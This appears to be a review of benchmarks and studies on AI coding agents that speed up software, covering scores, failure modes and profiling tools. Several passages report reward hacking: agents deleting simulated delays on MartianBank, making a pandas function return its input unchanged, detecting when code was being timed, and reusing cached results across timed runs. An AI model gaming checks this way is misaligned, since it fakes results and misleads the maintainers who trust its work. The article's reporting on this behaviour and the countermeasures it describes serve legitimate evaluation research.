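Zhang and colleagues combined three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenHands and Claude Code). Each of the nine configurations tried every task three times, for a total of 1,755 runs. The results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

The best configuration, GLM-5.2 in OpenHands, had an average score of 42.0, and the worst had 23.4. Across all runs, 16.7% restored the reference speed and 27.4% recovered part of the loss. The other 982 runs scored zero for these reasons:

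| Reason for a zero score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No performance gain | 478 | 48.7% |
| Incorrect behaviour | 201 | 20.5% |
| Broke the task's rules | 150 | 15.3% |
| Did not build | 111 | 11.3% |
| Did not start | 31 | 3.2% |
| Timeout | 11 | 1.1% |

The 478 runs without a gain passed every functional test and followed the rules. Such runs made up 67.6% of the zero scores for GLM-5.2, which had the highest average score and rarely broke the rules.

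The researchers measured the slowed and reference systems three times each before any agent run, and reused the averages throughout. Any later drift in the machine's speed could therefore make it hard to tell a small slowdown from no effect. Drift cannot explain most of the gains, since the median successful run cut latency by 62.8%.

Each task came with a load-testing script that the agents could run. The instructions asked them to read the important files, identify bottlenecks, change the code, save it and report the changes, but did not mention running the script, so an agent could follow every step without measuring anything. Zhang and colleagues write that agents "rarely iterate with measurement", but do not count how often they ran the script. The agents had time to measure more, since the average session lasted between 8 and 18 minutes, depending on the configuration, out of the two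 hours allowed.

Scores also varied widely between attempts at the same task. Depending on the configuration, 23% to 51% of tasks scored zero on at least one of three attempts and above zero on another. Taking the best of three attempts at each task would raise the overall average from 34.8 to 53.7. Load-testing all three versions and keeping the fastest could achieve much of that improvement without a better model.

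### Which faults agents could repair

MicroPerf-Bench describes nine design faults, but only eight appear in its tasks. Tasks with several faults count in more than one row here:

| Fault | Tasks | Average score | Runs with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services wait for work that could run in the background | 10 | 47.9 | 55.6% |
| Many small calls where one would do | 24 | 42.5 | 50.8% |
| A job split among too many tiny services | 21 | 38.7 | 46.7% |
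| Several services share one database | 10 | 34.9 | 44.1% |
| Messages omit data that the receiver must look up | 3 | 34.9 | 61.7% |
| Requests pass through a long chain of services | 11 | 31.3 | 45.5% |
| Many services depend on one central service | 17 | 21.6 | 31.2% |
| One service does too many jobs | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0% |

Making too many small calls between services is the N+1 pattern with services in place of database rows, and an agent can often see it in the code. A central service that delays all the others is harder to judge from the code, because the delay depends on how many requests arrive at once. Agents often removed only part of that delay or moved it to another service.

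Scores depended even more on the system than on the type of fault. Average scores were between 50 and 61 on four systems and between 6 and 12 on the other three. For the central-service fault, the average was 56.6 on Pitstop, a car repair application, but 4.3 on MartianBank and on the social network. The difference depends partly on whether most requests in the workload have to pass through the central service.

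On MartianBank, nearly half of the zero scores were for breaking the rules, mostly by deleting pauses that simulate a delay. Deleting them would reduce the measured latency without speeding up any real work.

### Five cheap reads inside a lock

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code found the right code but did not change it. The task was a movie-review system with 13 services and two added faults. The first fault made the system send each review in seven calls instead of one and read a cache five times instead of once. The second put those five reads inside a lock that only one request can hold at a time. Together, the faults raised the average latency from 30 to 4,261 milliseconds.

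The agent read most of the code, merged the seven calls into one and removed some other unnecessary work. It noticed the five reads and the lock but left them unchanged because it decided that "the 5 individual gets are cheap". It finished in nine minutes. Its version passed the functional tests but had an average latency of 5,952 milliseconds, a speed-up ratio of 0.72.

Each read is fast on its own. If each takes 0.1 milliseconds, a request that makes five reads holds the lock for 0.5 milliseconds, and the lock can serve at most 2,000 requests per second. At 1,900 per second, the queueing formula gives an average delay of 10 milliseconds, compared with 0.12 milliseconds if a single read replaces the five. Above 2,000 per second, the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts, so a delay of half a millisecond can grow to several seconds.

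Some of the measured slowdown may be noise, because small disturbances have a large effect on waiting times in an overloaded system. But the change clearly did not remove the bottleneck, and running the load script once would have shown that requests still took seconds.

The models could write the fix. Agents scored between 58.6 and 100 in 19 other runs on the same task, and every configuration had at least one such run. In another attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code decided to change the reads after all and scored 100.

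### Adding a profiling tool

Because so many changes missed the bottleneck, Zhang and colleagues gave one configuration, Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code, a tool that ran load tests, recorded profiles and traced requests between services. The agent could use up to two rounds of measurement per task.

The average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, higher than any configuration scored without the tool. The share of runs with a gain rose from 45.6% to 58.5%, and the share with full recovery rose from 22.6% to 30.8%.

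The measurements helped in a hotel-booking task with two faults: too many small calls and a shared database that made requests wait for one another. Without the tool, Qwen3.7-Max scored 0, 0 and 75.3 in three attempts. In one of the failed attempts, it read the code, ranked the small calls as the main problem and did not fix the waiting at the database. With the tool, it compared two versions under load, measured 22.2 seconds for one and 10.8 milliseconds for the other, and so identified the database as the main cause. It then fixed both faults and reduced latency from 42 to 8 milliseconds, for a score of 88.8.

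The researchers ran the tool only once on each task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The three runs without it had average scores between 37.9 and 40.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Scores rose considerably on the hotel system and Robot Shop, stayed the same on MartianBank, and fell on PetClinic and Pitstop. The experiment also does not show whether load tests alone would have been enough, without the profiles and traces. Taking the best of three attempts without the tool would have given this configuration 51.7, but would have required three sessions per task.

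### When more requests arrive at once

MicroPerf-Bench uses a fixed request rate, so it does not show how an agent's change performs as traffic grows. Peng, Patil and colleagues (2026) report a more successful experiment in *Beyond Local Code Optimization*, but it does not show this either. They gave agents based on GPT-5.2 a map of the calls and dependencies between the services of TeaStore, a sample online shop. The agents worked from this static analysis without measuring anything. Their changes included reusing network clients instead of creating new ones and removing an unnecessary lock.

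The researchers then sent 800,000 requests to each version. Throughput rose from 1,198 to 1,636 requests per second, and the average response time fell from 12.84 to 9.27 milliseconds, a speed-up ratio of 1.39. The slowest requests improved less, with the 99th-percentile response time falling from 26 to 23 milliseconds, a ratio of 1.13.

Multiplying throughput by average response time gives the average number of requests in progress, which was about 15 for both versions. The two main results, for throughput and response time, are therefore largely the same gain measured in two ways, and they apply to one level of load. Still, they show that static reasoning can work when it covers the connections between services.

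Language model servers have been tested with more simultaneous requests. *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents two hours to set up such a server on one graphics processor. The 15 agent configurations used models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since surpassed. When the server handled one request at a time, many agents beat the default settings of the standard serving programs, vLLM and SGLang.

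With up to 64 requests at once, no agent beat the default settings of vLLM or SGLang on average. The best agent reached 33.9 times the throughput of a simple baseline server, while vLLM's defaults reached 48.7 times and SGLang's 51.1. Failed runs counted as 1, which lowered the agents' averages. But even when the researchers scored each run by the best valid setup it had measured, the best agent reached only 37.2. Nearly all the agents used vLLM, so most would have done better with its default settings.

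Those defaults were hard to beat. An automatic search of vLLM's settings reached 46.7 in the same two hours, and only a search that included other serving programs did much better, at 89.0. Throughput depends on how the server groups requests, uses memory and handles uneven arrivals, so changing one setting can have unpredictable effects. The median agent run tried only one set of non-default settings.

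Newer models do better, but a measurement under load can still mislead them. In *ServerBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a server and choose how many sessions it should handle at once. The score is the value of the output that meets time limits, divided by the hardware's cost. In 13 of 33 cases, the agents' servers beat the best standard server. Claude Sonnet 5.5's server scored 1.30 with two sessions and 2.97 with 32. With 36, it produced more output, but more of it arrived late, so the agent chose 32.

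In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the number of sessions from 10 to 16 and changed the scheduling, and the score rose from 2.20 to 2.99 in a single 15-minute test. In the final half-hour test, the share of output value that met the time limits fell from 76.0% to 16.8%, and the score was 0.48, a third of the best standard server's score. The agent's test had happened to start with unusually few parallel requests. Zhong and colleagues discovered this by checking 128 other samples of the workload, which took less than eight seconds.

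Short tests generally overstated performance. On average, servers scored 1.42 to 1.70 times as high in five-minute tests as in half-hour tests, and 1.04 to 1.21 times as high in 15-minute tests. An agent that runs a short load test to save time may therefore choose more sessions than its server can sustain.

The content of the requests also matters. Claude Opus 5 tried a technique that speeds up text generation by guessing the next words from earlier passages. It dropped the technique after tests on random text showed no benefit. Opus 5.5 also found no benefit at first, but adopted the technique after testing it on 60 replies from the actual workload. When Opus 5 received feedback from its own replies, it reversed its decision, and its server then delivered 1.13 to 1.31 times as much value as one it built without that feedback.

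Work on whole systems also seems to need long sessions. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with the best of four runs, each a quarter as long. The best short run did about as well as the long one on single operations but reached only 77% of the long run's performance on whole systems, though this figure comes from just four comparisons. The extra time helps only if the agent measures the right code. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Flash timed 20 versions of a routine before it detected that every trial had run the same cached copy.

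## Finding the slow code in a large repository

Speeding up a large program takes three skills: choosing a workload that shows the problem, finding the bottleneck on that workload, and judging whether a measured difference is real. Even within a single repository, where the bottleneck cannot be in another service, an agent may have to search hundreds of thousands of lines. The benchmarks SWE-fficiency, GSO and SWE-Perf test agents on repositories of this size, and in the first two, the agent starts with a slow workload.

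Real requests seldom include a workload. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of all three benchmarks, points out that engineers usually start from profiles, traces or dashboards and must decide for themselves what to measure. When given the workload, the best models of early 2026 beat the original developer on about half of SWE-fficiency's tasks. Agents that have to find their own workload have done much worse.

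### What the agent receives and how it scores

All three benchmarks use performance changes that developers merged into popular projects, such as the Python libraries numpy and pandas. The agent starts from the code before the change, and the developer's version is the reference.

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) started with 96,457 PRs from nine Python projects and kept the 1,041 that mentioned performance, changed no tests and altered code that existing tests execute. Two of the researchers then wrote a workload for each PR, guided by its description and discussion. Writing the workloads took about 200 hours. The 498 PRs whose workloads ran clearly faster after the change became the tasks.

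*GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) used a language model to find performance changes in ten projects and write tests to time them. It ran the tests on the code before and after each change, and kept 102 tasks after manual review. About 60% of the tasks involve languages other than Python, such as C. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu et al., 2026) timed projects' existing unit tests, which check small pieces of code, before and after 4,413 pull requests. It kept 140 that made at least one test reliably faster.

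| | SWE-fficiency | GSO | SWE-Perf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 498 | 102 | 140 |
| Agent receives, besides the code | The workload used for scoring | One of the performance tests | Names of the functions that the timed tests call |
| Score | Agent's speed-up ratio divided by the developer's | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the developer's speed | Average reduction in running time |

The instructions for SWE-fficiency and GSO tell the agent to time the workload before and after editing the code. SWE-Perf withholds its timed tests from the agent so that it can't remove whatever the tests don't use.

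SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the developer's, so if the developer made a workload 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 1.2/5, or 0.24. A change that breaks the functional tests is scored as if the agent had changed nothing. GSO times several tests per task and combines their speedups with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of the inverse speedups. This keeps a large speedup on one test from hiding a slowdown on another. If a change makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another ten times as slow, the geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2.

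SWE-Perf's score is deliberately conservative. SWE-Perf runs each version 20 times, then shortens the base times in 1% steps. The gain is the largest reduction at which head is still significantly faster.

### Scores since 2025

The first results were poor. In 2025, Claude 4.0 solved under 5% of GSO's tasks and GPT-4o solved none. On SWE-Perf, the best agent cut running time by 2.26%, while the developers cut it by 10.85%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 15 models on SWE-fficiency, with an average of 0.225.

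When Chen and colleagues collected the public leaderboards on 30 April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2% on GSO. The top score on SWE-fficiency was still 0.225, and Opus 4.6 was third with 0.155. Stronger models have come out since.

A score of 0.225 suggests that the agent usually gets less than a quarter of the developer's speed-up, but on the median task Opus 4.5 came within 2% of it. The table shows how often several models fell into each outcome:

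| Model | Broke tests | Slower than base | Faster than base only | Faster than the developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19% | 18% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 18% | 34% | 8% |

The table has no column for "no measurable gain", so changes with no real effect count as slightly faster or slightly slower. Even so, the better models rarely submitted changes that slowed the code when they had the workload and instructions to run it.

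The average is low because SWE-fficiency also uses a harmonic mean across tasks. A task with the minimum score of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the sum of inverses, as much as 1,000 tasks on which the agent equals the developer. Chen and colleagues found that a single task made up a third of the sum for Opus 4.5. Without that task, the model's average would be about 0.34. When they raised the minimum score to 0.5, the average for Opus 4.6 went from 0.155 to 0.952 with the same code changes. Penalising bad failures heavily is legitimate, but it makes the average a poor measure of performance on a typical task.

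### Where agents edit and when they stop

To see whether agents had found the same bottleneck as the developer, Ma and colleagues profiled each workload before and after the agent's and the developer's changes and worked out which functions the time savings came from. They did this for five combinations of model and agent program, using only changes that passed the tests and ran faster than the original code.

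Between 69% and 75% of the developers' total gain came from functions that the agent had not improved. Files where the agent had improved nothing accounted for 37% to 48% of the total, and other functions in files it had improved accounted for 27% to 33%. In one pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet optimised a function deep in the call chain, while the developer gained more by changing a function closer to the workload, in another file.

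The analysis counts only the function the developer chose as correct, although changing a different one can sometimes work just as well. It also covers only older models, none of which scored above 0.05 on SWE-fficiency, so it can't show where newer models fall short.

Agents can also fail when they are told which files to change. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, written plans that described the developer's optimisation and named the files to change. It still solved only 5.7% of GSO's tasks on the first attempt.

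Agents also stopped early. On SWE-fficiency, they could take up to 100 actions, such as editing a file or running a script. When their final code was slower than the developer's, they had typically taken only 30 to 50. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents settle for the first measurable gain. However, runs in which the agent's code was faster than the developer's were the shortest, so forcing agents to continue might not help.

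An agent that has the workload can also overfit to it. One agent made a pandas function return its input table unchanged, which passed the timing workload but would break other programs. Others wrote code that checked whether the benchmark was timing it, or saved results from one timed run to reuse in the next. Ma and colleagues now reject code that inspects its caller this way, and they start a new process for every timed run.

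### Half a fix in pandas

In another pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the same lines as the developer but left most of the slow work in place. The task concerns columns stored in the format of Arrow, another data library. Comparing such a column with a value, for example to find all prices above 10, gives true, false or "missing" for each row. Pandas then converts this result into two compact arrays, one with the true and false values and one that marks the missing entries.

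The old code first converted the result into a general-purpose array. If any entry was missing, this array held a separate Python object for every row, which is slow to build and to read. The developer had Arrow replace the missing entries with "false" before the conversion, so the values could go straight into a compact array. Arrow supplied the markers for missing entries separately. The change made the workload run 20.5 times as fast.

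The agent added a fast route for results with no missing entries. For all other results, it got the markers from Arrow, as the developer did, but still converted the values through Python objects. Its version was 2.3 times as fast as the base code and scored 0.11. The workload presumably contains missing entries, because otherwise the fast route would have avoided the slow conversion.

The agent's version was a real improvement on the base, taking 43% of the original time. But the developer's version took only 5%, so almost nine tenths of the time the agent's version still took was avoidable. Timing the new version only confirmed that it was faster, while profiling it would probably have shown that the conversion was still the bottleneck.

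### Failed attempts on GSO

Shetty and colleagues used a language model to sort the failed runs of o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by type of failure, so the share of each type is approximate. In 25% to 30% of failures, the agent worked at the wrong level of the code. Libraries like numpy have a Python layer on top of compiled code, often in C, and the slow part may be in either. When the developer had changed C code, o4-mini didn't touch it 40% of the time. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4% of the others.

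In nearly 30% of its runs, o4-mini made a trivial change instead of looking for the cause. For the image library Pillow, it added compiler settings, while the developer had rewritten the code to process several pixels at once. In pandas, it wrote a date-formatting shortcut that covered only monthly periods in the default format. The shortcut made no measurable difference in GSO's tests, which also cover other cases.

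One agent measured its changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from the results. Its task was to speed up a numpy function that counts how often a piece of text occurs in each string of an array. It tried splitting the work among several processes, but this made the function slower because starting them took longer than the split saved. After several failures, the agent decided that numpy's string operations were "already highly optimized" and that the original code should stay. The developer had made the function much faster by moving the Python loop into compiled code. The agent's timings showed that its own changes didn't help, but a profile might have shown how much time the loop was taking.

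Some attempts did better than the developer's change. To count the images in a TIFF file, Pillow used to load them one after another. The developer added a simple check, while o4-mini rewrote the function to read only the few bytes that give the position of the next image.

### When the agent has to find a workload

SWE-fficiency and GSO test whether an agent can find and fix a bottleneck, but not whether it can choose a workload that reveals one. Ma and colleagues tested that skill separately by showing Gemini 2.5 Flash the original code and the developer's change, then asking it to write a workload that would show the gain. In 47% of cases, its workload showed no significant gain, even though the change was known to help. Human-written workloads showed a larger gain than the model's in 76% of cases.

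Gemini 2.5 Flash was a mid-range model and, unlike the human writers, did not have the PR discussion, so a current model would probably do better. But an agent using such a workload could discard a good change or keep a useless one, even if it repeated the measurement carefully.

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) hid the performance tests from agents altogether. It used 102 tasks from three Python libraries: pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. The agent received a description of the function to improve and the relevant kinds of input, and could take up to 50 steps. The three models passed the functional tests on 84% to 94% of tasks, but their changes produced a difference in running time distinguishable from noise on only 15% to 18% of tasks, compared with 93% for the developers' changes.

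GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It made the code faster on 86% of SWE-fficiency's tasks but produced a detectable difference on only 15% of SWE-Opt's. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because SWE-Opt allowed fewer steps, used a different agent program and applied a stricter rule for noise. But the gap is large, and SWE-fficiency includes tasks from the same three libraries. SWE-fficiency gives the agent the workload, which probably explains much of the gap.

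Input size matters here too. In one SWE-Opt task, the speedup from a change by Claude Sonnet 4.6 increased with input size, up to about 100 times on the largest inputs.

An issue report, in which a user describes a problem in words, is closer to a real request. *JETO-Bench* (Etemadi and Su, 2026) contains 91 tasks built from Java performance issues and the changes that resolved them. An agent using GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 13 of the tasks. Most of the projects had no test that showed the improvement, so an agent working on them would usually have to write its own.

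### The developers' changes on other machines

Chen and colleagues checked whether the developers' own gains were reliable enough to serve as a standard. They re-ran all 740 reference changes three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors. They then applied the rule that each benchmark had originally used to accept its tasks.

| | SWE-fficiency | GSO | SWE-Perf |
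|---|---|---|---|
| Reference changes | 498 | 102 | 140 |
| Faster than base in all 12 runs | 470 | 91 | 48 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | 411 | 39 | 11 |
| Median change in running time | −56.0% | −54.2% | −0.03% |

GSO's rule generally requires a speed-up ratio of at least 1.2 on every test, so many of its changes failed it on at least one machine even though they were faster than the base code. Most can still serve as targets for agents, although the exact target depends on the machine.

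SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, which is that its gains were too small to distinguish from the variation between runs, even though that variation was smaller than in the other two benchmarks. The tests it times were written to check behaviour and take 0.28 seconds on average, so they may barely run the code that the developer improved. An agent's score of 2.26% is hard to interpret when most of the reference gains disappear on other machines.

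These benchmarks do not test whether an agent can tell a real difference in speed from noise. The researchers do the final timing, so an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that measures carefully. On SWE-fficiency and GSO, the typical reference change makes the code more than twice as fast, which a few runs are enough to show. Every task also contains a known improvement, as in ProcArena and MicroPerf-Bench, so an agent never has to decide that a 2% gain is noise.

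### The best of ten submissions

Chen and colleagues also counted the tasks that remained unsolved when they took the best of ten public submissions for each, all from agents with different models. They used the 450 tasks from SWE-fficiency and GSO whose reference changes had passed every run. At least one submission matched or beat the developer on 384 tasks (85%), and at least one beat the base code on 449. On the 66 tasks where none matched the developer, the best submission typically reached 85% to 88% of the developer's speed-up.

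This does not mean that an agent has an 85% chance of matching the developer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)¹⁰**

If each attempt has only a 17.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 85% chance of including at least one success. Real submissions are not independent, because different models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. The best single submissions beat the developer on about 52% of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks. Ten independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a success, so the 66 unsolved tasks suggest that extra attempts help much less on the hardest problems.

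Someone also has to identify the best submission. Chen and colleagues could do so because the benchmarks supplied a workload, functional tests and a reference change. A maintainer with ten competing PRs would have to find a realistic workload, run every version on it and separate real gains from noise. The fastest of ten noisy measurements tends to be partly luck, so the maintainer would need to measure the winner again before relying on its speed-up.

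## Requiring agents to benchmark and profile

Maintainers have less to measure if each agent tests the speed of its own change first. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether instructions, tools, or training that rewards speed would make agents measure their changes or write faster code. Feeding timings back to the agent usually led to faster code. Access to a profiler helped in some experiments and made no difference in others.

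### Eighty-one bugs in .NET programs

*PerfBench* (Garg, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sundaresan, 2025) collects 81 real performance bugs from 32 projects built on .NET, Microsoft's software platform. The agent receives the issue report and the code from just before the developer's fix, without the version history. Half of the reports have 79 words or fewer. One describes a QR code library that runs out of memory and crashes. The agent gets no workload, so the task is closer to a real request than those in SWE-fficiency or GSO.

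The agent has to write its own benchmarks. The scoring system runs them before and after both the agent's change and the developer's fix. The agent succeeds if at least one benchmark improves, none gets worse and the project's unit tests pass. The benchmarks must use BenchmarkDotNet, a standard .NET tool that repeats each measurement and reports the mean, median and spread, as well as memory use. *DeepPERF* (2022), an earlier system for speeding up C# code, used the same tool to check its suggestions on 50 projects.

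Garg and colleagues compared two versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The ordinary version had a standard bug-fixing prompt, which told it to write a script that reproduces the error, edit the code, and rerun the script to confirm that the error is gone. The modified version's prompt told it to write benchmarks that also record memory use, optimise the code, rerun the benchmarks to confirm the improvement, run the unit tests, and report the results in a table.

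The modified version also had a tool that shortened the benchmark output. One benchmark run often prints more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), which can crowd out the rest of the task. The tool passed on only the summary table unless the run failed, in which case the agent saw the full output so that it could find the fault. This removed over 90% of the tokens from benchmark output.

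| Model | Version | Successes out of 81 | Average steps | Average cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 1 | 47 | $15.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | Modified | 12 | 84 | $23.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary | 3 | 62 | $7.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Modified | 16 | 49 | $5.03 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate rose from about 4% to 20%, and the cost fell by more than a third. With GPT-4.1, the cost rose by half. Both models are now old, and the figures come from the modified agent's developers, Garg and colleagues at Microsoft.

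The increase probably overstates how much better the fixes became. The ordinary prompt doesn't include an instruction to write a benchmark, but the scoring system requires one that improves. An agent that fixed the bug without writing a BenchmarkDotNet test therefore failed. Some of the gain must come from writing the required benchmarks. Running both agents' changes on benchmarks written by someone else would show how much. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the instructions and the output tool, because the modified version always had both.

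Even with both, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to fix 65 of the 81 bugs. It did best on input, output and data conversion, where it fixed 4 of 12 bugs. It fixed 6 of 33 memory problems, 2 of 14 concurrency bugs, which include deadlocks and faulty parallel code, and 1 of 8 problems in build and test tools. Successful fixes typically cut memory allocation by more than 20%, but many reduced processor time only slightly. The success rule has no minimum gain, so some of the smallest improvements may be noise.

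### What instructions change

PerfBench suggests that agents often skip benchmarks because the standard prompt is written for fixing bugs, and a slow program may have no error to reproduce. The same models could write and run benchmarks when told to.

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested added instructions on their own, using GPT-5.1 on GSO and on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-fficiency. The instructions explained how to use a profiler but let the agent decide when to run it.

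On SWE-fficiency, the agent with instructions at least roughly matched the developer on 44% of tasks, compared with 26% for ordinary OpenHands. On GSO, it did so on 16.7%, compared with 19.6% for OpenHands, a difference of only three tasks. However, it made the code at least 1.2 times as fast on 68% of GSO's tasks, compared with 46% for OpenHands, so it found more improvements without matching the developer more often. One likely reason is that GSO's tasks more often involve compiled code. In the SWE-fficiency sample, the developer's fix changed compiled code in only 12% of tasks.

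General advice about performance had even less effect. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to speed up 40 short loops in several languages and gave them written guidance on the programming language, parallel code and optimisation methods, along with some hints. The agents used three open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B.

Across 20 comparisons, agents with the guidance wrote code that ran 1.05 times as fast as code from agents without it (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11). Both groups used almost exactly the same number of tokens. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below a factor of 1.2 as unimportant, so they counted this result as no difference. The models may already have known most of what the guidance contained. By contrast, an instruction to run a benchmark adds a step that the agent might otherwise skip.

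### Offering a profiler

*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models to test whether agents skip profiling because they have no profiler. Agents rewrote 30 numerical routines to run on a graphics processor, first with profilers forbidden. Seven models then repeated all 30 with two Nvidia profilers available and mentioned in the task.

The agents ran a profiler in only 67 of these 210 sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 used one in every session, GPT-6.1 Sol used one in a single session, and two models never did. For 63 of the sessions that used a profiler, there were earlier correct solutions to the same routines to compare with. The new code was more than 10% faster in 23 of them and more than 10% slower in 22. For Opus 5.5 alone, nine routines became faster and nine slower.

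On 29 routines, GPT-6.1 Sol had access to a profiler but didn't run it, and its code was still 1.54 times as fast as before on average. The profiler cannot have caused that gain, but a second attempt or the changed prompt could have. Someone who only compared sessions with and without access would have wrongly attributed the gain to the profiler.

HPCAgent-Bench also includes a toolkit of profilers, with instructions for using them and reading compiler reports. Budanaz and colleagues tested the toolkit on 40 scientific routines, in seven combinations of model and language. On average, code from agents with the toolkit was 0.96 times as fast as code from agents without it, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.09. The researchers call the effect on speed inconclusive, but the interval suggests a large average gain is unlikely. Results varied widely between combinations. Qwen3.8-27B's GPU code was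 significantly slower with the toolkit, at 0.64 times the speed. Its Fortran code was 1.57 times as fast, but that gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The toolkit did save money. Agents used about 17% fewer tokens (interval 7% to 26%) when the researchers counted reused input at a tenth of the normal rate, as providers commonly charge. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) similarly reports that a system for optimising routines on graphics processors used more tokens when the researchers withheld profiles and other detailed measurements. In *Omokage*, however, sessions with a profiler were relatively more expensive for every model that sometimes used one. Agents may have used the profiler on harder routines, which would have cost more anyway.

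### Supplying a profile after every attempt

Deng and colleagues got a much larger effect with PerfAgent, a system that takes the choice away from the agent. The system runs a profiler before the agent starts and again after each version that passes the tests. The agent cannot stop at its first working version. It has up to five attempts within a $5 budget, and the system keeps the fastest correct version.

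Python's built-in profiler does not show what happens inside compiled code. PerfAgent instead uses py-spy, which interrupts the program 100 times a second and records which functions are running, including compiled ones. The system removes samples from the set-up phase and combines the rest into a list of the slowest functions and their callers. A language model then summarizes the list for the agent.

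In one GSO task, the agent had to speed up text replacement in numpy. Its first two versions ran 1.40 and 2.36 times as fast as the base code. New profiles showed that compiled code still spent a lot of time creating a separate object for every array element, so the agent wrote a dedicated routine in C, which ran 5.56 times as fast as the base. The next profile showed that the code was repeatedly calculating text length, and removing that calculation raised the speedup to 5.87 times. A fifth version reached only 5.85 times, so the system submitted the fourth.

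To find out which feedback mattered, Deng and colleagues ran four versions of the system. The table shows how often each one matched the developer, excluding solutions that cheated:

| Feedback after each attempt | GSO | SWE-fficiency sample |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 29.4% | 46% |
| Running time and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Running time and profile | 34.4% | 57% |
| Running time, tests and profile | 39.2% | 74% |

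When the agent had only the running time, adding a profile gained 5 percentage points on GSO and 11 on SWE-fficiency. When it also had tests, adding a profile gained 19 and 28 points. According to the researchers, a profile leads the agent to attempt larger changes, and the tests help it repair what those changes break. The 5-point gain could be due to chance, but the larger gains are less likely to be.

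Extra attempts do not explain all of PerfAgent's gain. On GSO, PerfAgent beat the best of five OpenHands runs, 39.2% to 26.5%, at about a quarter of the cost. OpenHands had an advantage in that comparison, because the researchers used the hidden tests to select its best run. On the SWE-fficiency sample, PerfAgent's lead was smaller, 74% to 68%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the profiling tool in MicroPerf-Bench also raised scores, and it too measured the whole running system. In both benchmarks, the agent has to find a bottleneck in a large body of code. The routines in *Omokage* and HPCAgent-Bench are mostly short, so the agent already knows roughly which parts take the most time, and a profile adds less. This could explain the different results, though the studies also used different models.

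### Timings without a profile

Plain timings help even on short routines. HPCAgent-Bench normally lets an agent submit drafts to a scoring tool, which runs them on hidden inputs and returns the speed-up. Without the tool, agents' code was 0.86 times as fast as with it on the short loops and 0.81 times as fast on the scientific routines. Agents with the tool used 42% more tokens on the loops and 78% more on the scientific routines. The tool also helped them find correct solutions, so timing was not its only benefit.

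*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) also found that feedback helped an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, choose how to rearrange loops. When the model was told whether each attempt was valid and how fast it ran, the best of five runs achieved a 28% higher speed-up than without feedback.

One graphics processor failed during Zhang and colleagues' *Omokage* experiments, and 27 sessions ran on it from start to finish before anyone noticed. These sessions became an unplanned test of agents that could not measure at all. The agents still produced correct code in 23 of them, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's matrix multiplication routine was 5.5 times as fast when the model could run it on a working processor. Two weaker models lost little speed on most routines because they mainly called Nvidia's own library, which is already well tuned.

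The session records also suggest that agents neglect speed, even when they can measure it, because a slow version doesn't stop their work as a compilation error does. The open-weight models ignored or missed 34% of performance errors, such as a version that ran slower or a benchmark that silently failed, while the closed models missed 9%. Both groups missed only about 2% of engineering errors, such as code that did not compile.

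A team can also alert the agent automatically when its code is slow. OpenAI's Codex, for example, supports hooks, which run a script when the agent uses a tool. A hook can run the project's benchmark after an edit and return the result to the agent, even if the agent would not have run the benchmark itself.

### Twenty runs of the same agent

Agents vary so much between attempts that most of these experiments could miss a useful effect. Budanaz and colleagues ran each setup 20 times. On a text-search routine, Qwen3.8-27B's speed-up ratios ranged from 0.51 to 99.5, with a median of 9.65. Five runs used the textbook algorithm and had a median ratio of 0.90, so at least three submitted code slower than the reference. Four others processed several characters at a time on parallel threads and had a median ratio of 79.4.

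Lowering the model's randomness setting to zero narrowed the range to between 1.8 and 10.9 but also eliminated the fastest solutions. At the normal setting, the same model's ratios varied much less on a machine-learning routine whose reference was already parallel, ranging from 1.07 to 1.45.

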